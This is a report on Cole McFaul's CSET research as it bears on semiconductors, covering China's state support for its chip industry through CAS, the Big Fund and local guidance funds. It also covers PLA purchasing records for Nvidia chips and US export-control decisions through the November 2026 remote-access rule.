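# Cole McFaul on China's semiconductor industrial policy and US responses

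## What McFaul has published on chips, and the background it assumes

Cole McFaul studies China's science and technology system and technological competition between China and the United States. He was a Senior Research Analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. He has written about computer chips, or semiconductors, mostly in work on other subjects: South Korea's AI industry, China's main scientific academy, and what the Chinese armed forces try to buy. The background to all of this work is China's long effort to build its own chip industry and the American response, which combines limits on what China may buy with public money for factories in the United States.

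CSET's biography of McFaul now describes his post there in the past tense and lists no later employer. A byline from April 2026 still listed him in the post, so he probably left after that. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists him as a nonresident fellow at its Global China Hub, but its entry still places him at CSET, so it is unclear where he works now. Before CSET, he researched the political economy of China's foreign engagement at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, and at Stanford University, where he took both his degrees. He is not Michael McFaul, the Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, who argues for "selective, not total, decoupling" from China in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026).

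CSET lists no separate study by Cole McFaul of Chinese chip subsidies or of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds domestic chip manufacturing and research. It also lists none by him of government guidance funds, the Chinese investment funds that use public money to draw other capital into favoured industries. A further search found no such study either. Other people's work for CSET covers this subject, including a brief by CSET's Will Hunt on how to divide the CHIPS Act's incentives among types of chip, and reports published in September 2026 on tracking AI chips and on the chip industry's workforce. McFaul has therefore given no known estimate of what Beijing spends on chips or assessment of the American subsidies.

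### The works that bear on chips

Six pieces matter most here, all of them joint work.

- August 2023: in *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, McFaul, Husanjot Chahal, Rebecca Gelles and Margarita Konaev measure the country's standing in AI by its hardware, patents, investment, research and talent.
- October 2024: in *Fueling China's Innovation*, McFaul, Hanna Dohmen, Sam Bresnick and Emily S. Weinstein study the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a state body that runs research institutes, universities and investment companies and that helped to found the chip designers Cambricon and Loongson.
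- September 2025: in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou use 2,857 contract award notices to work out who supplies AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.
- December 2025: in *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips*, an opinion article for the Washington newspaper The Hill, Bresnick and McFaul argue against relaxing US controls on advanced AI chips.
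- February 2026: in *China's Military AI Wish List*, Emelia Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examine more than 9,000 requests for proposal (RFPs), the notices in which PLA units state what they want to purchase.
- April 2026: in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick ask whether American compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, helps the PLA to develop and deploy military AI.

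McFaul's shorter works include a contribution on AI to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *U.S.-ROK Tech Cooperation* (2024), a report on cooperation between the United States and South Korea, and *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article he wrote with Bresnick and Probasco. He has also commented in the press on South Korea's chip industry and on the American decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

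These works vary in how much they cover chip policy, and their titles don't reliably indicate it. The South Korean brief has a full section on semiconductors, but on Chinese state support McFaul and colleagues write only that China is "allocating enormous state resources" to chip manufacturing, without giving a figure. The wish-list report draws on thousands of documents but has fairly little on chips, because Probasco and colleagues set aside most of the requests for semiconductors for later research. The April 2026 article takes up some of that material. In it, McFaul and Bresnick list economic trade-offs and China's "technological indigenization efforts" among the important questions in the debate over controls, but address only the military one.

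### How chips are made

A chip is a sliver of silicon with a very large number of transistors, tiny switches that carry out calculations. Engineers first design the circuit using specialised software, and a company can do this without owning a factory. Nvidia, the American firm whose processors train many of the world's AI models, designs its chips and pays TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture them. This is why McFaul and his co-authors usually write of "U.S.-designed" rather than American-made chips.

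The next stage is fabrication, in which machines in a factory called a fab build the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Other plants then cut up the wafer and test and package the chips. These stages often happen in different countries. South Korea sent almost 59 percent of its chip exports to China in 2022, but a sizable portion was finished silicon sent there only for assembly, testing and packaging before going to buyers elsewhere. McFaul and colleagues therefore warn against using the export figures to measure how much either country depends on the other.

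Fabs in turn depend on equipment from very few suppliers. The critical machines are for lithography, the step in which light projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer patterns, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML has a virtual monopoly on these machines, so the Dutch government can close off the ordinary route to the newest chips by blocking their export. When CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* surveyed the field after the events of October 2023, China's leading maker of lithography machines had just announced one for 28-nanometre chips, while the industry's most advanced chips were at two to three nanometres. Bresnick, McFaul's frequent co-author, wrote alone in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Beijing still could not do without foreign firms for advanced lithography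 and that China continued to lag in chip design.

The industry sorts chips into generations, or nodes, labelled in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller and more densely packed transistors. McFaul and colleagues describe transistors that "measure only 3 nanometers", though the number is now more a name for a manufacturing generation than the length of any part. Advanced chips come from the newest few nodes. Mature chips, also called legacy chips, come from older ones, usually 28 nanometres and above, and go into cars, household appliances and industrial machinery. The boundary between the two shifts as newer nodes are introduced, and writers differ on where to draw it.

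Mature chips are still valuable, and Bresnick judges that Chinese companies are increasingly competitive in them. The market for advanced chips is much harder to enter. In 2023, according to McFaul and colleagues, only two firms could make commercially viable logic chips at five nanometres and below. TSMC had 67 percent of leading-edge capacity and South Korea's Samsung had 31 percent.

AI needs both logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which hold the data. Most large AI models run on logic chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a large model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, and a chip with more and smaller transistors can do more of it for the same money and electricity. A developer with older chips can use more of them, but the system then costs more, uses more power, and spends more of its time passing data between chips.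 Processors also sit idle when data arrives too slowly, so the makers of AI systems want high-bandwidth memory, which delivers a lot of data at once. Bresnick reports Chinese advances in this type of memory too. He also points out that some uses of AI, particularly computer vision, can manage without advanced chips, so a shortage of them would slow some Chinese projects much more than others.

China can make some advanced chips without the best machines. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre chip. CSIS relays widespread reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the chip using older deep ultraviolet lithography. This usually means exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Bresnick calls the process Chinese firms now use to make AI chips "highly inefficient". On this account, China has more trouble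 making enough good chips at an acceptable cost than making them at all.

### The policies and their vocabulary

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through grants, tax breaks, state investment, procurement or research funding. In the South Korean brief, McFaul and colleagues describe how South Korea's government steered resources into industry, technology and education from the five-year plan of 1962 onwards. It shielded the chaebol, family-led conglomerates such as Samsung, from competition while pushing them to invest heavily in research. McFaul and colleagues credit close coordination between government, industry and universities with helping the country overtake larger and more advanced economies in chipmaking and other fields, though they acknowledge that the model has shortcomings. South Korea is thus a successful precedent for China's use of state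 support to catch up in chips, but it built its industry with access to foreign technology that the United States now denies China.

China's stated aim is self-sufficiency, meaning the ability to design and make the chips and chipmaking tools it needs without foreign suppliers. This requires more than having factories in China. Nearly 20 percent of the world's capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip was in China in 2021, but that share included large plants owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi reportedly made 48 percent of the company's DRAM, the memory a computer uses while it is running. By June 2026, Bresnick writes, Beijing had also instructed data centre operators to source more than half of their chips, and chip factories half of their tools, from domestic producers.

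US export controls are rules that forbid the supply of listed technology to listed countries, users or uses, or require a licence for it. Some apply to the product, so a chip above a certain performance needs a licence whoever in China orders it. Others apply to the customer, and the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence. In 2019 the first Trump administration used such restrictions to cut Huawei off from key American semiconductors. A listed company can get around controls on customers by buying through an unlisted firm. CSIS quotes an executive at a chip equipment maker who had seen some Chinese buyers change their names from one quarter to the next.

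Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into military development. China's state defence conglomerates have historically struggled to develop the technology that AI-based warfare requires, as Probasco and colleagues note, so the PLA looks to commercial suppliers. The policy makes it harder to sell chips to Chinese civilians without the chips reaching the military, and US officials have cited it to defend controls that cover the whole country. In much of his recent work, McFaul uses purchasing records to try to determine how far the fusion has gone in practice.

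The current contest over chips between the United States and China began with three government decisions. In May 2015, China's State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade the country's manufacturing in ten sectors, with chips among its priorities. In August 2022, the United States enacted the CHIPS Act, which provided $52.7 billion, according to CSIS's *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness*. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department announced controls intended to keep China from getting high-end chips and the equipment and know-how to make them.

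The department tightened those controls in October 2023. The products they kept out of China included Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models. In December 2025 the second Trump administration opened a licensing route for sales of the more powerful H200, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new controls on AI and semiconductors. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, regards the new controls as the most serious effort so far to close loopholes in the older rules, but finds that significant ones remain. All six works by McFaul and his co-authors listed above predate the November 2026 controls.

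## How Chinese state support reaches chip companies

Chinese chip companies get state support through four main channels. The simplest is a grant or tax break, which gives the state no stake in the company. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies with money from the central government and other state investors, and may get its money back. Provinces and cities also invest in companies through local guidance funds, and usually want some benefit to the local economy in return. Finally, public research institutes found companies and supply them with people, technology and early money. McFaul and his co-authors have studied this last channel by examining the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). The evidence on the other three comes from other researchers and the press.

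The best-known estimate of China's spending on chip policy, $142 billion from 2014 to 2023, does not break the money down by channel. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026) takes the figure from Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body. No other government in that comparison spent half as much. Kennedy's text attributes a sum of this size to the Big Fund alone, but the accompanying chart labels it as all semiconductor policy spending, and the fund's first two phases raised only about $48 billion combined. If the total is right, most of the money came through other channels, but the total does not show how much was grants and how much was tax breaks.

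The state also helps as a customer. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, cite a Reuters report that China began requiring domestic AI chips in state-funded data centres in November 2025. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips. Such a rule guarantees Huawei and Cambricon sales even where Nvidia's chips are better.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences as founder and investor

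CAS reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and oversees 115 research institutes. In their October 2024 study, McFaul and colleagues used policy documents, budget reports and company filings to trace CAS's money and companies, and two databases of scientific papers to measure its research. One database, CSET's own, is mostly in English and runs from 2010 to 2023, so they could use it to compare CAS with foreign institutions. The other, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, is mostly in Chinese and identifies the institute behind each paper, but the researchers could use it only up to 2021.

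Researchers at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) often name their institute on papers and leave out CAS, so a simple search for CAS would miss much of its work. McFaul and colleagues therefore matched the subsidiaries to CAS, though their count still omits some papers by CAS universities and laboratories. They found that CAS publishes more scientific and technical papers than any other institution in the world. They treat citations as an imperfect sign of quality. For chip companies, the study relies much more on filings and the websites of CAS bodies than on these counts.

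The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) spent 36 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on basic research in 2021 and 62.8 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) in 2023. The 2023 figure was 28 percent of China's basic research spending, a share that had fallen since 2014. China puts a smaller share of its research money into basic research than the United States does. The CAS spending is not a subsidy specifically for chips. CAS runs observatories and botanical gardens as well as an Institute of Semiconductors and an Institute of Microelectronics, and McFaul and colleagues do not estimate how much of the budget goes to chips.

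CAS has had reason to go into business since the 1980s, when national reforms cut government funding for research institutes and pushed them towards the market. Under its plan for 2016 to 2020, CAS was to incubate 5,000 companies and provide technology services to at least 20,000. It supports companies by licensing its inventions, doing contract research, opening its facilities to industry and investing.

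Several bodies invest in companies, and the main one is Chinese Academy of Sciences Holdings, set up in 2002. A venture capital arm, CAS Investment Management, backs early-stage companies in fields including semiconductors. Hanna Dohmen, one of McFaul's co-authors, adds a third, CAS Star, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025). By April 2024, CAS Star managed four funds and had invested in more than 470 technology companies, including the AI developer Zhipu. Universities and individual institutes also have their own investment companies.

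### From one institute to three companies

The Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing is the clearest example in the chip industry. It has long launched companies, which received support in stages. In 1984 it gave seed money to 11 of its researchers, whose firm became the computer maker Lenovo. Its later offshoots include Sugon, which makes supercomputers, Cambricon, which designs AI chips, and Loongson, which designs central processors, the general-purpose chips that run a computer.

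1. The state paid for the research. As a CAS institute, the Institute of Computing Technology has public money, laboratories and trained staff before any company exists. More than half of the papers it published between 2010 and 2021 dealt with AI.
2. The institute set up an investor. It wholly owns Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan Asset Management, which invests in computing technology and helped it launch all three companies.
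3. The new companies kept their access to the institute's experts and facilities. CAS also formed an alliance to make Sugon more competitive in high-performance and cloud computing, which, as Dohmen describes it, combined the company's resources with those of seven CAS institutes.
4. Successful companies then financed others. In 2014 Sugon and Chinese Academy of Sciences Holdings together provided seed money for Hygon, another designer of central processors.

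One company can also receive support through more than one channel. Cambricon has reportedly received substantial investment from both CAS and the Big Fund's second phase, according to Kennedy.

The US Commerce Department has put the institute and all three companies on its Entity List. Dohmen dates the listings to 2019 for Sugon and Hygon, 2022 for the institute and 2023 for Loongson. The department said it listed the institute for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. A listing reflects a judgement about security risk and is not evidence that a company makes good chips or a profit.

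McFaul and colleagues give no amounts for the three launches, so the cost of the support can't be worked out from this case. Their evidence that the asset company helped is the company's own website. They chose well-known companies and do not count the institute's failures, so the case gives no success rate. It also doesn't show whether the same engineers would have found private money. Even a prominent offshoot like Cambricon may not fill the gap that matters most to Beijing, since its chip, according to Kennedy, is useful for running AI models but not for training them.

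McFaul and colleagues write that CAS's overall contribution to moving technology into industry needs more study, and that its success on research measures does not make China's model better than other countries'. They also see a conflict between its three roles. CAS scientists who chase commercial projects may neglect basic research, but CAS depends on business income and could lose it by doing too much basic research. And because CAS advises the government on science policy, it may oppose reforms that would help the country but weaken CAS. Dohmen told the commission that the model had produced significant successes but had been "plagued by inefficiencies".

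### The Big Fund

China issued its first chip policy in 1994 and for twenty years relied on state-owned champions and joint ventures with foreign firms. Kennedy finds that these produced little. In 2014 China changed its approach and set up the Big Fund, which has raised money three times. The amounts below are from Fortune (2024), and the targets are from TrendForce (2026), a market research firm citing the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei.

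| Phase | Year | Capital raised | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | The whole supply chain, from design and materials to packaging |
| II | 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | The whole supply chain |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Advanced packaging, equipment, materials and computing chips |

The third phase is slightly larger than the first two together. The Finance Ministry holds the biggest stake, and the other investors include state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments.

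A deal in June 2026 illustrates how the fund works as an owner. The chipmaker SMIC bought 49 percent of its Beijing manufacturing subsidiary from five shareholders, including the Big Fund, and paid with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The deal made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder, as Cao (2026) reports in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*. SMIC received no new cash but gained a larger claim on a factory that state money had already helped to finance, while the fund swapped a stake in that plant for a stake in the parent company.

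The fund's record includes serious failures. In 2022 the authorities arrested Zhao Weiguo, the head of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had rapidly bought companies and built factories with state backing. They accused Zhao of mismanagement and billions of dollars in losses, and at least eleven other chip executives disappeared from public view. American Affairs' *The Purges That Upended China's Semiconductor Industry*, written that winter, described the industry strategy as close to collapse. That assessment is now out of date, because the memory maker YMTC, which Unigroup founded, has since become a leading company. In May 2025, *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (Ho 2025) placed YMTC at the world frontier in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. The fund is hard to judge by its scandals alone, since a group can waste a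 great deal of public money and still leave a strong company behind.

The scandals slowed the third phase. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), officials have been cautious about paying out money, and the central government delayed the phase while it changed the fund's oversight. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported the phase's first investment only in September 2025, about sixteen months after the fund-raising. The money went to a unit of the equipment maker Piotech that works on hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly. That same month, YMTC registered a $2.9 billion expansion backed by state investors from its home province, Hubei, but not by the Big Fund.

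### Local guidance funds

Together, guidance funds have much more committed capital than the Big Fund. Their total had reached 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, according to a count by the Chinese firm Zero2IPO that Wang cites in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. This total is a poor guide to chip spending because it measures what investors have promised rather than what they have paid in, and because it covers 2,178 funds for every kind of industry, including infrastructure partnerships. Without those partnerships, it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan. Wang also counts the Big Fund as a guidance fund, so the two totals should not be added.

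State money usually reaches chip companies through several intermediaries. In late 2025, for example, Beijing launched a national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan. It invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds whose managers, typically private venture capital firms, choose the companies. Beijing aims to attract as much as a trillion yuan from regional and private investors over the national fund's life.

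Each layer adds conditions. Wang explains that national funds may plan for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results before they move. Many also require a company to bring investment back to the area. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares. A chip company that needs a decade to develop a product may therefore face demands to repay investors within a few years. State insurers could be more patient. Li (2026) reports in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* that in July 2026 China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan chip fund.

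The funds also tend to crowd into whatever Beijing has just favoured. Wang gives examples from AI more broadly, where many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. In chips, Ho describes cities that each try to build a complete supply chain and subsidise uncompetitive local firms to keep them going. A city that has invested in a company also has a motive to promote it. Before a trade exhibition in October 2025, a Shenzhen official hinted at a big surprise from SiCarrier, a toolmaker the city backs, but the announcement fell well short. One Chinese commentator accused the city and SiCarrier of inflating the value of the company's future shares, according to the 2026 American Affairs article.

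Researchers disagree about whether this waste is deliberate. Duchâtel and colleagues report that many Chinese analysts regard overcapacity as intentional, with the state tolerating too many producers for a while and then letting the weak ones fail. Ho argues that outsiders overstate how much of this is planned. In Ho's account, local governments compete because Beijing judges their officials on local growth, and central officials have repeatedly warned against the resulting price wars. Ho's explanation fits those warnings better, but the outcome can be the same under both. Competition cuts prices, manufacturers learn by producing in volume, and a few strong firms survive, such as YMTC in Wuhan and the memory maker CXMT in Hefei.

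### How close China is to self-sufficiency

Chips are the only one of the ten Made in China 2025 sectors in which the government missed its targets, according to Duchâtel and colleagues. Chips remain a priority for the government. In September 2026 the authorities released a plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030 that lists "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its measures for basic industrial strength (People's Daily Online, *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, 2026).

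Kennedy calls China's push into advanced chips a "disruptive failure" because China has improved but remains far behind the leaders, while its spending and the foreign response to it have upset the world market. *Innovation under Pressure*, in American Affairs, stresses how fast China is replacing foreign tools and attributes some of that speed to US export controls. The two accounts are compatible, since Kennedy focuses on how far China still trails the leaders and the article focuses on its progress.

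The shortage is greatest in AI chips. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and puts this at less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. American Affairs gives an upper bound of three million AI chips a year for all Chinese designers, assuming 100,000 wafers with 30 working chips on each. But the article forecasts that Chinese factories will be able to process about that many wafers every month at advanced nodes by the end of 2026, so the bound holds only if most of that capacity goes to other products. Some of it will, because Huawei's smartphones also need advanced chips.

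Part of the problem is SMIC's poor yield, or the share of chips on a wafer that work. Kennedy cites a reported 20 to 40 percent for SMIC and 90 percent for TSMC, and does not expect SMIC to get past seven nanometres without better lithography machines. *Innovation under Pressure* says SMIC has had limited output at five nanometres, but by early 2026 its author had found no Chinese product that clearly contained a five-nanometre chip made by SMIC in commercial volume.

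Progress in lithography is the hardest to verify. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light, and suggested that a machine fit for mass production would not come before 2030. An American Affairs article says it could come sooner, based partly on unconfirmed industry claims. A working production line also needs extremely precise mirrors, light-sensitive coatings and nearly flawless masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. China has no known supplier of the most advanced machines for making those masks. SMIC now depends on ASML for its deep ultraviolet machines but appears to be testing a Chinese one. Other tools are further along, and the American Affairs article predicts that by 2028 new Chinese factories will be able to get half their tools from domestic makers, even without state support.

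Mature chips are China's strongest area. Kennedy finds that SMIC and another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, have substantially raised their share of this market, and Duchâtel and colleagues list a target of half the world's mature capacity by 2030. Chinese producers have tried to win customers by undercutting foreign competitors, and Kennedy warns that the new factories could lead to a glut like those in solar panels and electric cars.

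## The case for limiting China's access to US chips

Chinese factories cannot yet supply enough good AI chips, so Chinese developers still want American ones, and Washington must decide how many they can buy. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick argued for limits because they expect greater access to American compute to strengthen the PLA. A House committee was about to discuss a package of bills on chips and chipmaking tools, but McFaul and Bresnick took no position on the bills.

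### Two routes to the Chinese military

The first route runs through China's civilian AI companies, in four steps:

1. Commercial labs, as far as the two authors know, build China's most capable AI models.
2. The labs trained many of those models, including DeepSeek's, on US-designed chips.
3. PLA units are adopting the models for military work.
4. Controls that leave the labs with less compute slow their progress, and so slow the PLA's use of advanced AI.

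The second route is direct. PLA units try to buy US-designed chips, or to rent time on computers that contain them.

A ban on sales to military customers could in principle close the direct route, but it would not stop a civilian lab from buying chips lawfully and then releasing a model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does. To restrict that lab's access to chips, the United States has to limit how many China as a whole can buy, and which ones. The case for country-wide controls therefore depends mostly on the four steps.

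The purchasing documents support the third step best. McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that used a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key information, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for computer attack and defence, that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. A further request linked a DeepSeek model to propaganda and "psychological attack".

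The second step needs other evidence, since a request for a DeepSeek model does not show which chips DeepSeek trained it on. The step may also become less true, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips to run their models, and Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish. PLA units can keep using models that the labs have already released, and some of their projects call for models much smaller than the best available. Labs can also partly catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Chinese labs distilled American models, but don't discuss it further. Their conclusion is plausible, since running models also takes chips, but they don't estimate how long a given cut in compute would delay a lab, or how much that delay would matter to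 a PLA unit.

### What the purchasing records contain

McFaul and his co-authors used both contract award notices, which name the winner, and requests for proposals (RFPs), which a unit publishes before it has a supplier.

For the September 2025 report, McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to select 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The set leaves out classified purchases and is missing a batch of notices from early 2023, and the researchers don't treat it as representative.

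That report is about suppliers and does not count chips, but it bears on how controls should work. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The United States had not sanctioned the vast majority of these companies or most of the research institutions. A list of forbidden customers would have to cover a very large and changing group of small firms. CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI* quotes McFaul as saying that this breadth "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". His remark is in tension with the case for chip controls, though it still implies that the United States has some ability to constrain the PLA.

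The RFPs in the February 2026 report come from the same two years. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate them, then read a large subset by hand, checking the Chinese originals. They found requests for chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, and concluded that relaxing the controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and deploy military AI. They think units were often experimenting, because many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Outsiders can't easily check the documents, which are no longer online and which the report doesn't cite individually because they are sensitive.

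For the April article, McFaul and Bresnick looked at documents up to 2026 and found hundreds of requests for proposals for advanced US-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100s for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures using DeepSeek's and Alibaba's AI models. In July 2025, another buyer sought a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, to run simulations. In July 2024, a unit had asked for 10 million core hours, about a year's work for 1,140 processor cores, on a supercomputer whose operator could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

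WireScreen, which sells intelligence on Chinese firms, reached similar findings from its own records. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), by the company's director of strategic affairs, describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and a network of 374 companies. The records name several controlled Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. Costello concludes that export controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the Chinese military from getting American compute.

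WireScreen's total is hard to compare with CSET's. It includes government buyers outside the military and, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, covers 2019 to 2025, so it starts before the controls of October 2022. CSET's more than 9,000 RFPs cover all kinds of AI products, and only some mention chips. Costello writes that the PLA "continued acquiring" the chips, while The Wire China writes more cautiously that it sought them. WireScreen also has a commercial reason to show that such records are valuable. Still, two groups working separately have found persistent Chinese military demand for Nvidia's products.

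China's defence sector was buying American-designed AI chips before the US export controls. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET brief, examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify in the purchase records. It found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei. By contrast, many of the recent documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology.

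### What sixteen chips amount to

The largest AI training clusters contain 100,000 chips or more. Sixteen H100s are 0.016 percent of a cluster that size, and a laboratory with only sixteen could not train a leading model in a useful amount of time. Even 500 requests that size would total 8,000 chips. That is fewer than the roughly 10,000 H200s that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained by November 2026, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

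However, the laboratory planned to use existing models, so it did not need to train a leading one. The larger of these has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two of the chips can store the whole model and sixteen can run several copies. Small purchases are therefore weak evidence about China's ability to build advanced AI, but they can be enough for a military unit to use it.

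The sixteen chips may also never have arrived. A supplier may fail to find them, offer a substitute or not bid at all, and the unit may cancel the project. Requests can also overstate the trade if a unit repeats a failed tender and researchers count it twice, or understate it because the PLA buys some things in secret. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents do not allow them to assess the scale on which the PLA uses American chips, and Probasco and colleagues likewise say that RFPs do not show whether the PLA adopted what it asked for.

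Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that there was little to worry about. He told CNN that Chinese commanders know they can't depend on American technology because the supply "could be limited at any time". Thorbecke (2025), in *Huang Is Right About the Real China AI Race*, called this optimistic. McFaul and Bresnick respond by pointing to the requests, some of which PLA units published after the controls were in force. The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants American chips, but weaker evidence against Huang's narrower point about reliance, since a military can experiment with a foreign chip in a laboratory and still refuse to build a weapon around it.

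McFaul has accepted part of that point. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg columnist Karishma Vaswani (Taipei Times, 2025) that "it's early days" for the PLA's use of commercial AI hardware. He said that if the PLA was willing to work through the cybersecurity risks, it might deploy highly capable AI systems, which would be "very worrying for American power".

Defenders of chip sales can also reply that the amounts are too small to matter. The numbers above give this argument some weight for direct purchases by the PLA, but it has almost none for access through civilian labs, because a PLA unit that adopts a DeepSeek model benefits from the chips DeepSeek trained it on without buying any.

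### From the H200 decision to the November 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. Vaswani estimated that the H200 was roughly six times as capable as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could then sell there. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule allowing these sales. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

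Before the rule, officials started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they judge each application on its merits if the chip falls below two limits. One is on memory bandwidth. The other is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Exporters must also meet several conditions:

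- Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the chips may not go to military users or uses.

These conditions target direct military use of the chips. A civilian lab could meet all of them, train a better model on its H200s and release it, and a PLA unit could then download the model. Only the cap on volume limits how much compute such labs can accumulate, and it rises as Nvidia sells more in the United States.

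Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

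Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Earlier that month, according to AsiaOne, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

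While these sales were stopping, Washington also tightened controls on remote access to American chips. A Chinese company can use these chips without importing them by renting compute from a data centre in another country. On November 15, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, to bring such access into line with the limits on shipping chips to China.

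*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the rule's terms, which took effect on November 19. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That equals about 571 chips at the January rule's ceiling. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

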